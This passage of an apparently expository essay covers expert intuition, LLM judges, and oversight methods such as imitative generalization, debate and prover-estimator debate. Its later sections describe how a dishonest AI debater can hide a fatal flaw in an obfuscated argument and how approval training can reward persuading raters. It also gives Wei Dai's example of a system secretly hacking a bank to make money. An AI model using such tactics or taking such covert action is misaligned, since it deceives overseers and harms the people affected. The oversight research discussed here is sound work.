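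Kahneman had tried something similar as a young psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers rated recruits on six traits, one after another, and then closed their eyes and guessed how good a soldier each would be. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman recalls that the sum of the six ratings predicted soldiers' performance much better than the army's earlier interviews had, and that the final guess did just as well. Much of the support for the protocol comes from research on structured interviews like these, so its value for large one-off decisions is less certain.

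The protocol suits a tree of workers because each question can go to a different worker, and the person at the top needs to read only a short table of scores. But that person can't notice anything the questions left out unless someone also looks at the original material.

### Model judges and rubrics

Developers now use language models to grade other models' answers, and they too must choose between whole and split judgments. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describe three kinds of rubric, or set of grading criteria. A holistic rubric leads to one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions. They favour explicit criteria because a single overall score reveals little about what was wrong with an answer.

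*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) broke down professional judgment in this way for 1,100 questions about law and finance. Professionals wrote 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria for each question and weighted each one from −10 to 10. The criteria were not supposed to overlap, so that an answer would not lose points twice for one mistake, a safeguard that MYCIN's rules lacked. On 101 tasks, two experts grading the same answers agreed with a kappa of 0.59, and GPT-4.1's grades matched the experts' slightly better, at 0.61. A model can therefore apply such criteria about as consistently as a professional. This agreement doesn't establish that the weighted total matches an experienced lawyer's judgment of the whole answer.

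Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared split and whole judgments directly. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to say whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A candidate that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. There were four procedures, each carried out in a single call:

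- Split the candidate into claims and check each one against the reference.
- Give an overall verdict with a holistic rubric that mentions correctness, completeness and unsupported detail.
- Split the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covers each one.
- Split both.

On ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings, half of the 400 candidates were exact copies of the reference and half contained only the first half of the answers. The judges' accuracy was:

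| Procedure | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Holistic rubric | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Split the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Split both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

Across four models, the holistic rubric was 7.25 to 15.5 points more accurate than splitting the candidate answer into claims. A list of the claims in an answer doesn't show which claims are missing. For example, one candidate correctly gave the date the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment but left out its passage through Congress, which the reference covered. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete candidates when it split the candidates, compared with 87% when it split the references. The holistic prompt mentioned completeness and the main prompt for splitting the candidate did not, but the gap remained in a smaller test where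 Zhang added completeness to the splitting prompt.

The ranking changed when the task was to catch false statements. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong candidates were mostly common misconceptions, splitting the candidate was 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate than the holistic rubric. The ranking also depended on what counted as a correct verdict. Zhang labelled 60 of the candidates by hand and was more lenient about omissions. Against those labels, splitting the candidate got one or two more answers right than the holistic rubric for every model, and splitting the reference got the fewest right. So what to split should depend on which errors matter. Splitting the reference also requires a good reference answer, which overseers usually lack when the system knows more than they do.

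*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a milder kind of splitting. Three language models graded answers from seven benchmarks, either with one criterion per call or with the whole rubric at once. They gave a separate verdict on each criterion under both methods, so neither produced a holistic judgment in Meehl's sense. The study mainly compared these judges with cheaper models that return probabilities without writing text, and its conclusions were the same for both grading methods. This is consistent with the two methods working about equally well, but it provides little evidence about judges that give only one overall verdict.

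The same experiments suggest that averaging may help model judges less than it helped Goldberg's psychologists. Averaging cancels errors that differ from judge to judge, but not errors they share. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on the criteria where Jev, one of the cheaper models, was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time. Independent errors would have produced about 50%.

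## When an expert's intuition can be trusted

Einhorn's formula could predict survival only because the doctors' ratings of each biopsy contained real information. Before building a tree around an expert's impressions, someone has to check whether those impressions are reliable. Kahneman and Klein concluded that reliability depends on two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

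An expert can use valid cues without being able to name them, as a small child does when telling dogs from cats. Cues can also be valid without making the outcome certain. Good poker players lose many hands but still learn to recognize favourable bets. Predicting a stock's future price fails the first condition, because the current price already reflects any useful public information. Fighting a fire in a skyscraper whose steel frame has lost its heat shielding fails the second. There may well be warning signs, but hardly any firefighter has seen enough such fires to learn them.

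### Skilled recognition and biased judgment

Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree, because Klein had spent much of his career studying experts' successes and Kahneman much of his studying errors. Klein's view grew out of his work with fire commanders. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. In the officers' accounts of 32 incidents, they identified 156 points where the commander could have done more than one thing. At 127 of these, the commander recognized a familiar type of situation and knew what to do. The commanders compared options at only 18 and had to invent something new at the other 11.

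Klein calls the usual pattern recognition-primed decision making. The commander imagines carrying out his first idea, adjusts the plan if he foresees a problem, and turns to the next most plausible action only if no adjustment works.

Experts can also recognize when something doesn't fit. One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was becoming very hot and very quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues infer he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the weak effect of the water didn't match the usual pattern.

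The interviews show how commanders decide, but they are weak evidence that the decisions were good. Klein and colleagues did not set out to assess the quality of the decisions, and they found some errors of judgment. They also found that recognition was less useful in an oil pumping station fire that burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had seen. More than half of the decisions there required comparing or inventing options.

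Chess provides a more controlled test of recognition. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave a master, a strong amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at each position from the middle of a real game, then asked them to set up the pieces from memory. With about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

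Chase and Simon attributed the difference to chunking. A master can hold only about as many items in short-term memory as anyone else, perhaps five, but each item can be a familiar group of four or five pieces. Random boards contain few of these groups. Chase and Simon estimated that masters know 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns, which help them think of good moves as well as remember positions.

The 1973 experiment tested only one player at each level, and the strongest did not outperform the weakest on random boards. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) compared 13 sets of results, including that one, and found that the strongest players did better than the weakest on random boards in the other 12. Players rated 400 points higher recalled only about one more piece on a random board, compared with about five more on a real one.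 Gobet and Simon think that masters know so many patterns that a few appear on random boards by chance. The lesson for someone relying on an expert is that the skill is largely limited to cases like those the expert learned from.

Researchers in Kahneman's tradition studied intuitions that come from mental shortcuts instead of experience with the task. In 1969 Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experienced researchers and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many subjects various studies would need. Their intuitive answers broke statistical rules they knew. People also tend to answer an easier question in place of a hard one. When told that a student named Julie read fluently at age four and asked to guess her university grades, most people choose grades about as impressive as her reading, although early reading predicts university grades poorly.

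### Why confidence is not evidence

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of ten cents, but the right answer is five. About half of the students at the most selective American universities got it wrong, as did up to 90% at some other universities. A wrong intuition comes to mind as easily as a right one, and people can't tell from how an intuition feels where it came from.

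Confidence also depends on how consistent the available information is, and weak evidence can be consistent. Three glowing references for a job applicant will be more convincing than one, even if they all repeat the same former manager's opinion and so add no evidence. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt he knew each of them and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as confident about the next candidate.

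According to *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), people who say they are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters are an exception. In a study from the 1970s, it rained 90% of the time when they gave a 90% chance of rain. Their stated confidence is therefore useful, but we know this from their forecasting record, not from how sure they sounded.

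Experts may be better at judging whether a case is unusual than at judging whether their intuition about it is right. Kahneman and Klein point out that noticing an anomaly is a form of pattern recognition directed at the outside world. It may therefore be more useful to ask experts whether anything about a case looks odd than to ask how sure they are.

### Which experts have reliable intuitions

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers in the two traditions reached different conclusions because they studied different kinds of work. Those who found expertise tended to study fields with stable subject matter, such as physics, while those who found error tended to study predictions of human behaviour. Shanteau's review found reliable skill among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, among others. Experienced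 stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly.

Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some tasks and badly at others, which Kahneman and Klein think is typical. For example, an auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at sensing fraud. A financial analyst may value a company well but be unable to predict whether its share price will rise. The test should therefore cover the exact task the expert will have in the tree.

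Shanteau also found that experts tend to do better on problems that can be broken into parts. The most trustworthy intuitions may therefore concern tasks that could have been broken down anyway, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use intuition on tasks that can't be.

Feedback can also mislead. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*, calls a learning environment kind if people get accurate and timely feedback on their judgments, and wicked if the feedback is missing or misleading. In a wicked environment, people can become confident in responses that are wrong. One example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

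Hiring is a wicked learning environment because managers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done. Suppose a manager hires 20 of 100 applicants and 16 of them do well. If 64 of the 80 rejected applicants would also have done well, choosing at random would have worked equally well, but the manager, who sees only the 20 hires, could mistake the result for a good eye for talent.

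How well people can forecast politics depends on the exact question. Over fifteen years, Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task is impossible. In later tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, however, thousands of people forecast whether events would happen by a set date, such as the UN General Assembly recognizing a Palestinian state. *How generalizable is good judgment* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that the top 2% each year, called superforecasters, went on to become more accurate. If luck had put them at the top, their scores should have fallen back towards the average. They did about 30% better than US intelligence analysts on the same questions.

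Some political events are predictable, at least over shorter periods. The superforecasters were not specialists in the subjects they forecast, so credentials would have been a poor way to find them. But they worked in teams that shared information and reviewed their mistakes, so their results don't measure unaided intuition.

### Four checks before relying on an intuition

An overseer can first ask whether the expert ever finds out how their judgments turned out. If the expert sees outcomes only years later, or only for the cases they approved, they may have had little chance to learn.

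If outcomes do arrive, the next step is to ask for the expert's track record. It should cover every judgment in a period, each written down before the outcome was known, because people remember their successes better than their failures. It should also be long enough to rule out luck. If a thousand people guess at random whether the stock market will rise or fall each year, and the two are equally likely, about one of them will be right ten years in a row. The expert should also do better than someone who always gives the most common answer.

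Where no outcomes are available, the overseer can still find an upper limit on an expert's accuracy by giving her the same cases twice. Suppose a surveyor looks at photographs of 100 cracked walls and says which of them will need repair within five years. A month later she sees the same photographs in a different order and changes her mind about 30 of them. Each wall either will or won't need repair, so one of her two verdicts on each of those 30 walls is wrong. That makes at least 30 of her 200 verdicts wrong, so her accuracy is at most 85%. It is that high only if she is right about all of the other 70 walls. If she is right about 56 of them, her accuracy is 71%.

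A similar limit applies if she rates the damage on a scale. Suppose her two sets of ratings have a correlation of ρ, and the differences between them are random. If the best possible judge of these photographs would reach a correlation of R with the true damage, her own correlation can't exceed

R × √ρ.

With R = 0.8 and ρ = 0.49, the limit is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Averaging four separate ratings of each wall would raise it to about 0.71 if her random errors are independent.

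Doctors also judge the same case inconsistently. In a 1998 study that Mellers and colleagues describe, 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. The two estimates for the same patient differed by more than ten percentage points 38% of the time and by more than twenty points 13%.

Consistency alone is little evidence of expertise. A surveyor who says "no repair" for every wall is perfectly consistent, so she must also give different verdicts on walls that differ. An astrologer could meet both requirements and still be unable to predict anything.

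The fourth check is to compare experts with one another. If two surveyors disagree about 40 of the 100 walls, the same arithmetic limits their average accuracy to 80%. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because experts may have learned the same mistake. As Larrick and Feiler note, doctors agreed for centuries that bloodletting worked.

An intuition that fails these checks may still be useful as one input among several, but a formula will usually combine weak cues better than the expert does.

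### Do the conditions apply to trained models?

Kahneman and Klein wrote about people, but both conditions concern what can be learned from experience, so they should apply to trained models too. A model trained to predict infections, using records of which patients developed one, gets clear feedback on every case and can practise on far more cases than a nurse sees in a career. However much it trains, it can learn valid cues only if the records contain them.

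Training on human approval gives feedback that is just as quick and clear, but it teaches the model which answers raters like, not which are correct. This may be close enough when raters can recognize a correct answer. But if they share a false belief, the model gets higher scores for repeating it, and it may become very good at predicting approval while learning nothing about the facts. A persuasive answer can also raise its own score by changing the rater's mind, much as the physician's examinations confirmed his predictions of typhoid. Training a model to rank research proposals by approval would add another problem, because nobody learns how the rejected projects would have turned out.

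A model's confidence, like a person's, is not a safe guide unless someone has checked it against outcomes. One can do this by grouping the model's answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group are right. For questions without checkable answers, one can measure only how often the model agrees with people, which is weaker evidence. The agreement between GPT-4.1 and the legal and financial experts in PRBench is an example.

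The four checks need some changes for models. A track record should use events that happened after the model's training data ends, because earlier outcomes may be in that data. It also applies only to the version tested, since further training can change the model's judgment. Repeating a case is easy, because a fresh copy has no record of the earlier answer. But a model set to give its most likely answer each time may produce exactly the same answer, so it is better to vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording or the order of the facts. Comparing models with one another can be especially misleading because they may share errors, as happened with the judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested.

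## Turning an intuition into reasons that can be checked

A track record can show that an expert's intuition is reliable, but it doesn't help anyone else reach the same verdict. Explicit reasons might, if they led to the same verdicts as the intuition. Workers without the expert's experience could apply them, and an overseer could check each one. But the reasons people give may have nothing to do with their choice, as happened with the shoppers who chose between identical stockings. Anyone who wants to replace an intuition with reasons therefore has to find out whether other people can reach good verdicts with those reasons, and whether the expert's own verdicts depend on them.

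### One page of instructions for sexing chicks

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males within hours of hatching, long before the birds look different. A professional sexer opens the chick's vent, examines a pinhead-sized bump called the bead for about half a second, and decides. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98% right. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they do it.

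Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed and watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. Biederman had puzzled over a set of 18 published pictures on and off for almost two decades without finding the difference between the sexes. Carlson circled the critical area in each picture. Once the researchers knew where to look, they saw that the bead there bulges outwards in males and is flat or curves inwards in females. They came up with most of the wording of this description themselves, and Carlson agreed with it when they showed him a sketch.

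They put the rule on one page, which took about a minute to read, and tested it on students and faculty members who knew nothing about chicks. The last column adjusts for how common each type of chick is.

| | Correct on the 18 pictures | Adjusted for how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | 84.1% |

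Sixteen other novices took the test twice without instructions, and their accuracy fell slightly, from 59% to 54%.

The novices had not become better sexers than the professionals. There were only five professionals, and none had ever seen pictures of this kind. With a live chick, they can vary the pressure of their fingers until the bead is easier to read. The novices didn't have to handle a chick. The page also left out much of what professionals spend years learning. The professionals reported taking an average of about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy and more than three years to reach their best, mainly because some types are extremely rare. Biederman and Shiffrar think that sexers recognize the rarest types by their resemblance to earlier examples, and that an album of pictures would speed up this learning.

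The pattern of mistakes suggests that the professionals rely on the bead's shape. Before instruction, novices and professionals mostly found different pictures hard, and the correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture was 0.21. After instruction, it was 0.82. Teaching novices a rule that professionals don't use could also have raised their accuracy, but it probably wouldn't have led them to make the same mistakes as the professionals.

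One picture provides more direct evidence, because the camera angle made a female chick's bead seem to bulge outwards and all five professionals called the chick male. An overseer can run the same test deliberately by changing only the feature the expert cites and seeing whether the verdict changes. For example, if an expert cites a stocking's colour but always chooses the one on the right, rearranging the stockings will reveal the mismatch.

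Chick sexing was a favourable case because one visible contrast carried most of the information. Biederman and Shiffrar accept that some tasks may have no such contrast, and that people would then have to compare many cues at once.

### When giving reasons makes a judgment worse

Putting a judgment into words can change it. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and later asked them to pick the robber out of a lineup. People who had written a description of his face were about 25 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who had done an unrelated task. The researchers called this effect verbal overshadowing.

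Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment for a joint report in 2014. When participants wrote the description 20 minutes after the video, just before the lineup, they were 16 percentage points less likely to identify the robber. When they wrote it immediately after the video and then did something else for 20 minutes, the difference was only four points. So the effect is real but depends heavily on timing. Every lineup included the robber, so the experiments can't show whether describing a face weakens people's ability to recognize it or makes them more reluctant to choose anyone.

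Timothy Wilson and Schooler found a similar drawback in 1991, when 49 students tasted five strawberry jams that professional tasters had ranked from very good to very bad. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the professionals, with an average correlation of 0.55. The correlation was 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler argue that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words and then adjust their preferences to fit. The study was small, and professional tasters may not be the right standard for what a student enjoys. But in a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons were also less likely to choose the courses that former students had rated most highly.

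An overseer can reduce this risk by recording the expert's verdict before asking for reasons. This conflicts with the advice to score the parts of a decision before forming an overall view, since an early verdict may influence the scores. With several experts, the overseer can ask some for only a verdict and others to score the parts, then use the outcomes to judge which group to rely on.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

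AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations, and it doesn't explain its moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of the concepts it had learned and teach them to people.

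They assumed that a concept corresponds to a vector, or list of weights, that one can apply to the network's internal activations (the numbers it computes for a position). AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. For each concept, the researchers looked for a simple vector v, with most of its weights equal to zero, such that

v · a⁺ ≥ v · a⁻

at every step. Here a⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and a⁻ for those along a worse line. Such a vector picks out something the better plan has more of. Reversing the inequality finds things that the better plan avoids. To favour advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

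Most of the resulting vectors were useless, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. First, they tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts that could be reconstructed better from activations from AlphaZero's games than from those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

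Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. With so few puzzles and no comparison group, this is only modest evidence that they learned these particular concepts. Seeing the solutions may have taught them to look for strange moves in general, and the new puzzles may have been easier for some concepts.

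In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so White could give up the queen a few moves later and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, White would be lost. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also describes cases in which a grandmaster named AlphaZero's move but did not choose it. In those cases, the player evidently had the idea but lacked a sense of when it works.

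The grandmasters learned from examples, without written rules or being told which puzzles belonged to the same concept. Schut and colleagues tried to describe some of the concepts in words but warn that their descriptions may not capture them fully. The study therefore suggests that people can acquire some of a program's intuition, but not that anyone can turn it into reasons an outsider could check. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65% accuracy. A description in ordinary chess terms may therefore leave out much of what determines the network's moves.

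### Searching for instructions that people can use

Biederman and Shiffrar's page let novices do roughly what professionals had learned to do from experience. Paul Christiano proposed a way to search for such pages automatically, and Beth Barnes later described a simplified version called imitative generalization. It is meant for when a model has learned from more data than any person could study, and people want to apply what it learned to new cases that may differ from the old ones.

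1. A program proposes a text z, which might contain rules, background facts and estimates.
2. People judge how probable z seems before they look at the data. This probability is the prior.
3. People read z, look at one old case at a time, and say how probable each possible answer is. Because there are too many cases for people to get through, a model learns to imitate these judgments.
4. The program searches for the text with the highest value of log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z), where xᵢ is an old case and yᵢ is its correct answer. The sum is called the log-likelihood, and it is high if people who rely on z give high probabilities to the correct answers.
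5. People use the winning text to answer a random sample of the new cases. A second model learns to imitate them and answers the rest.

The second model trains on the same kind of cases it later answers. Only people using the text have to apply lessons from the old cases to the new ones.

Barnes uses the example of photographs of dogs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. Suppose there are 100 photographs and two candidate texts. One says that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and people give it a prior of 1 in 100. The other says that a husky is any dog in a picture with a white lower half, and its prior is 1 in 100,000. The rule about snow is easier to apply, so people who use it give the correct label a probability of 0.98 on average, compared with 0.95 for the other text. With natural logarithms and these made-up numbers, the scores are:

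| Text | Log prior | Log-likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a wolf | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.7 |
| White lower half | −11.5 | −2.0 | −13.5 |

The method chooses the text about wolves, so people will correctly label a husky standing on grass. A neural network trained directly on the photographs might have learned to detect snow. But the prior gives the better text only a fixed advantage, while the advantage of the rule about snow grows with every photograph. In this example, the method would choose the rule about snow with more than about 220 photographs. It would then need either a stronger prior or some photographs of huskies without snow.

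In imitative generalization, people have to make predictions with the text, so a text that merely sounds good gets a low score. A simpler approach would be to train a model to explain its predictions and penalize explanations that sound suspicious, but those explanations might not describe how the model makes its predictions. Barnes described imitative generalization as a research proposal with serious open problems, not a working algorithm.

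One problem is the size of z. To compete with a network trained on billions of examples, z would have to contain most of what the network has learned, and Christiano later expected it to be about as large as the network. Some of that knowledge may also be hard to put into words. A blind person working from text alone, for example, would have to calculate from the pixels whether a picture contained a dog's ear. Barnes suggested that z could include a neural network with a written label on each part. But if the part that detects snow were labeled "husky," z could still score well on the old photographs, so people would have to notice the mistake from the network's structure.

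Christiano originally suggested handling a very large z by having another model produce any part of it on request, with amplification or debate to help people use it. This may work for predictions, since a question about one dog requires only a few entries. The prior is harder, because it is the probability that everything in z is true. If z contains 1,000 independent statements and each is 99% likely, the chance that all are true is about 1 in 23,000. If they all restate the same fact, the chance is 99%. People who judge one statement at a time can't tell these two cases apart.

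Judging statements in pairs doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a four-sided die has landed, and z gives three statements about the result: "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3". Each statement has a probability of a half, and each pair has a probability of a quarter of being true together, but all three can't be true. If we change the third statement to "1 or 4", these probabilities stay the same, but all three statements are true if the die landed on 1. Workers who see at most two statements would send up identical reports for both versions, so this split fails the swap test.

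### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano start from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something, generalizing from data and reasoning step by step. Debate is a way to check step-by-step reasoning. They tested it with human debaters and judges on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal mistake that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

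To build such an argument, the dishonest debater chooses a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then defends that claim with further claims chosen in the same way. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent claims like this are all true is about 1 in 1,000. At least one is almost certainly false, but the debater doesn't know which.

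Factoring large numbers shows how both sides can know that an argument is flawed without being able to find the flaw. A computer can quickly show that a large number is not prime, but finding its factors may be infeasible. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one claim is false but can't say which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano think that a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, but they found the physics arguments much harder to tell from honest ones.

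Spot checks don't help much. If an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, checking ten at random finds the mistake only 10% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it requires checking 95 steps. If each step instead has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 100 are right is only 37%. Checking ten steps and finding them all correct raises that chance only to 40%. For the whole argument to have a 95% chance of being right, each step would have to be about 99.95% certain, and few people can tell that apart from 99%. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed at least 99% confidence at the ends of even honest arguments, a requirement the researchers considered probably unreasonable.

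An honest debater can't always avoid this by giving the real reason for an answer. A physicist may be right to be 90% sure of something because of long experience with similar problems, but a layperson can't check that experience. The physicist has to replace it with an argument from simpler principles, which may be so long that even the physicist couldn't find a mistake in it. Similarly, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument short enough for an AI system to check may become too long to be feasible if a person has to be able to judge every step.

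### Making the other side find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose debate rules that stop the side making the argument from benefiting from a flaw that nobody can find. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, states how probable each subclaim is, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's figure is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a question that a person can judge.

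In the last round, a prover that says "too low" scores the truth of the subclaim (1 or 0) minus the probability the estimator gave it, and saying "too high" reverses the sign. Suppose the prover has split a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it averages zero. Under the older rules the prover would probably have won, because its opponent had to find the false subclaim. An honest prover that knows the answers to its subclaims can gain from the estimator's mistakes. Each later round has higher stakes, so the estimator doesn't benefit from lying in the early rounds.

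Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this against any dishonest prover with limited extra computation. The bound contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only for small splits.

An honest prover can rely on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. Someone would have to overturn 100 of the 400, or a quarter of them, to remove the majority, so the claim that most studies support the drug has ρ = 4. If a conclusion instead requires 100 separate steps to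 be right, it can be certain to be wrong even when each step has only a 1% chance of error. This happens if exactly one step is false and each is equally likely to be that one, so ρ = 100.

The honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρ^(d + 1), where d is the number of rounds of splitting and the last round is worth up to 1. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1/256. With ρ = 100 it is 1/100,000,000, which would be almost useless for training a model. The rules are designed to be safe when an argument is unstable, so they reject true conclusions along with false ones. They would probably also reject the honest physics arguments in Barnes and Christiano's debates, where a mistake at any of many points could undermine the whole argument.

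The guarantee also assumes that the two systems have similar knowledge. A much stronger prover might be able to find weaknesses in its argument that the estimator would miss. And if people consistently misjudge the final questions, the rules will reward the wrong answers. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found an error in the original version's main theorem and fixed it in a July 2026 revision by changing the definition of stability. That revision recommends experiments with the protocol but doesn't report any, so the case for the protocol still rests on the proof.

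An argument tree can be made more stable by supporting its conclusion in several independent ways instead of through one long chain. For a large change to a program, for example, the prover could supply many tests, so that doubts about any one of them wouldn't defeat the case for the change. But if the tests all rely on the same incorrect file of expected results, they can all pass while the program is wrong.

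## Learning a skill inside a tree of short-lived workers

A student can often solve an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook because solving many simpler problems has built up concepts and habits that suggest what to try. In the 2018 talk that Ought published, Stuhlmüller described such exercises as particularly hard for factored cognition. A tree would have to give the exercise to people who have 15 minutes each and haven't read the earlier chapters.

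Suppose the exercise is to show that a projection has no eigenvalues except 0 and 1. A worker can follow pointers to the definitions. A projection is a linear map P that has the same effect applied twice as applied once, so P² = P. A number λ is an eigenvalue of P if Pv = λv for some nonzero vector v. Applying P to both sides gives Pv = λ²v, so λ = λ², which is true only of 0 and 1. Anyone who knows the definitions can check each line, but a newcomer has to stumble on the idea of applying P a second time, which a student who has done thirty exercises on projections will do almost by reflex.

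The time limit causes this problem by design, because it keeps workers from building up unrecorded knowledge, such as a student's growing skill. The workers would have to write down what a student remembers. Turning the relevant pages into precise statements would be a start, but Stuhlmüller said he wasn't sure how to replace the rest.

### Translation and the impoverished overseer

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised a similar problem about translation. A bilingual person has learned from a huge number of examples and can use that knowledge only by reading a sentence and translating it. For example, "Elle a pris la mouche" means "she took the fly" if it is about a trout, but "she took offence" if it is about a colleague. Workers who each see three words can't resolve this ambiguity, which a translator who has read the whole page may not even notice.

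Christiano proposed splitting the task anyway, even though the translations would get worse because no worker would see a whole sentence. After enough rounds of amplification, the system might know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. He called the result an impoverished overseer, one that can answer only the billion most common questions.

He accepted this for security. Some messages might persuade or confuse a worker into not cooperating, and short, common questions are less likely to do so. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million randomly generated questions would include no such message, but not that 10^30 would. The system could then make up for its lost abilities by learning from outside sources, such as books and human experts, and storing what it learned.

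In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai (2018) replied that the system would also lose much of its ability to understand instructions. People can't fully state how they work out what a request means, or how they help someone while leaving that person in control. Someone with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence has two meanings, and the system would likewise take instructions too literally without realizing it. If a user told it to make money, it might secretly hack into a bank because it didn't know the user would object.

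Wei Dai doubted that outside sources would solve this. Long conversations with human experts might corrupt the experts' judgment, and the system would then learn from that. Short exchanges would still leave out the same knowledge. He also asked why, if the workers only carry out mechanical steps as "human transistors", the algorithm shouldn't run on a computer instead.

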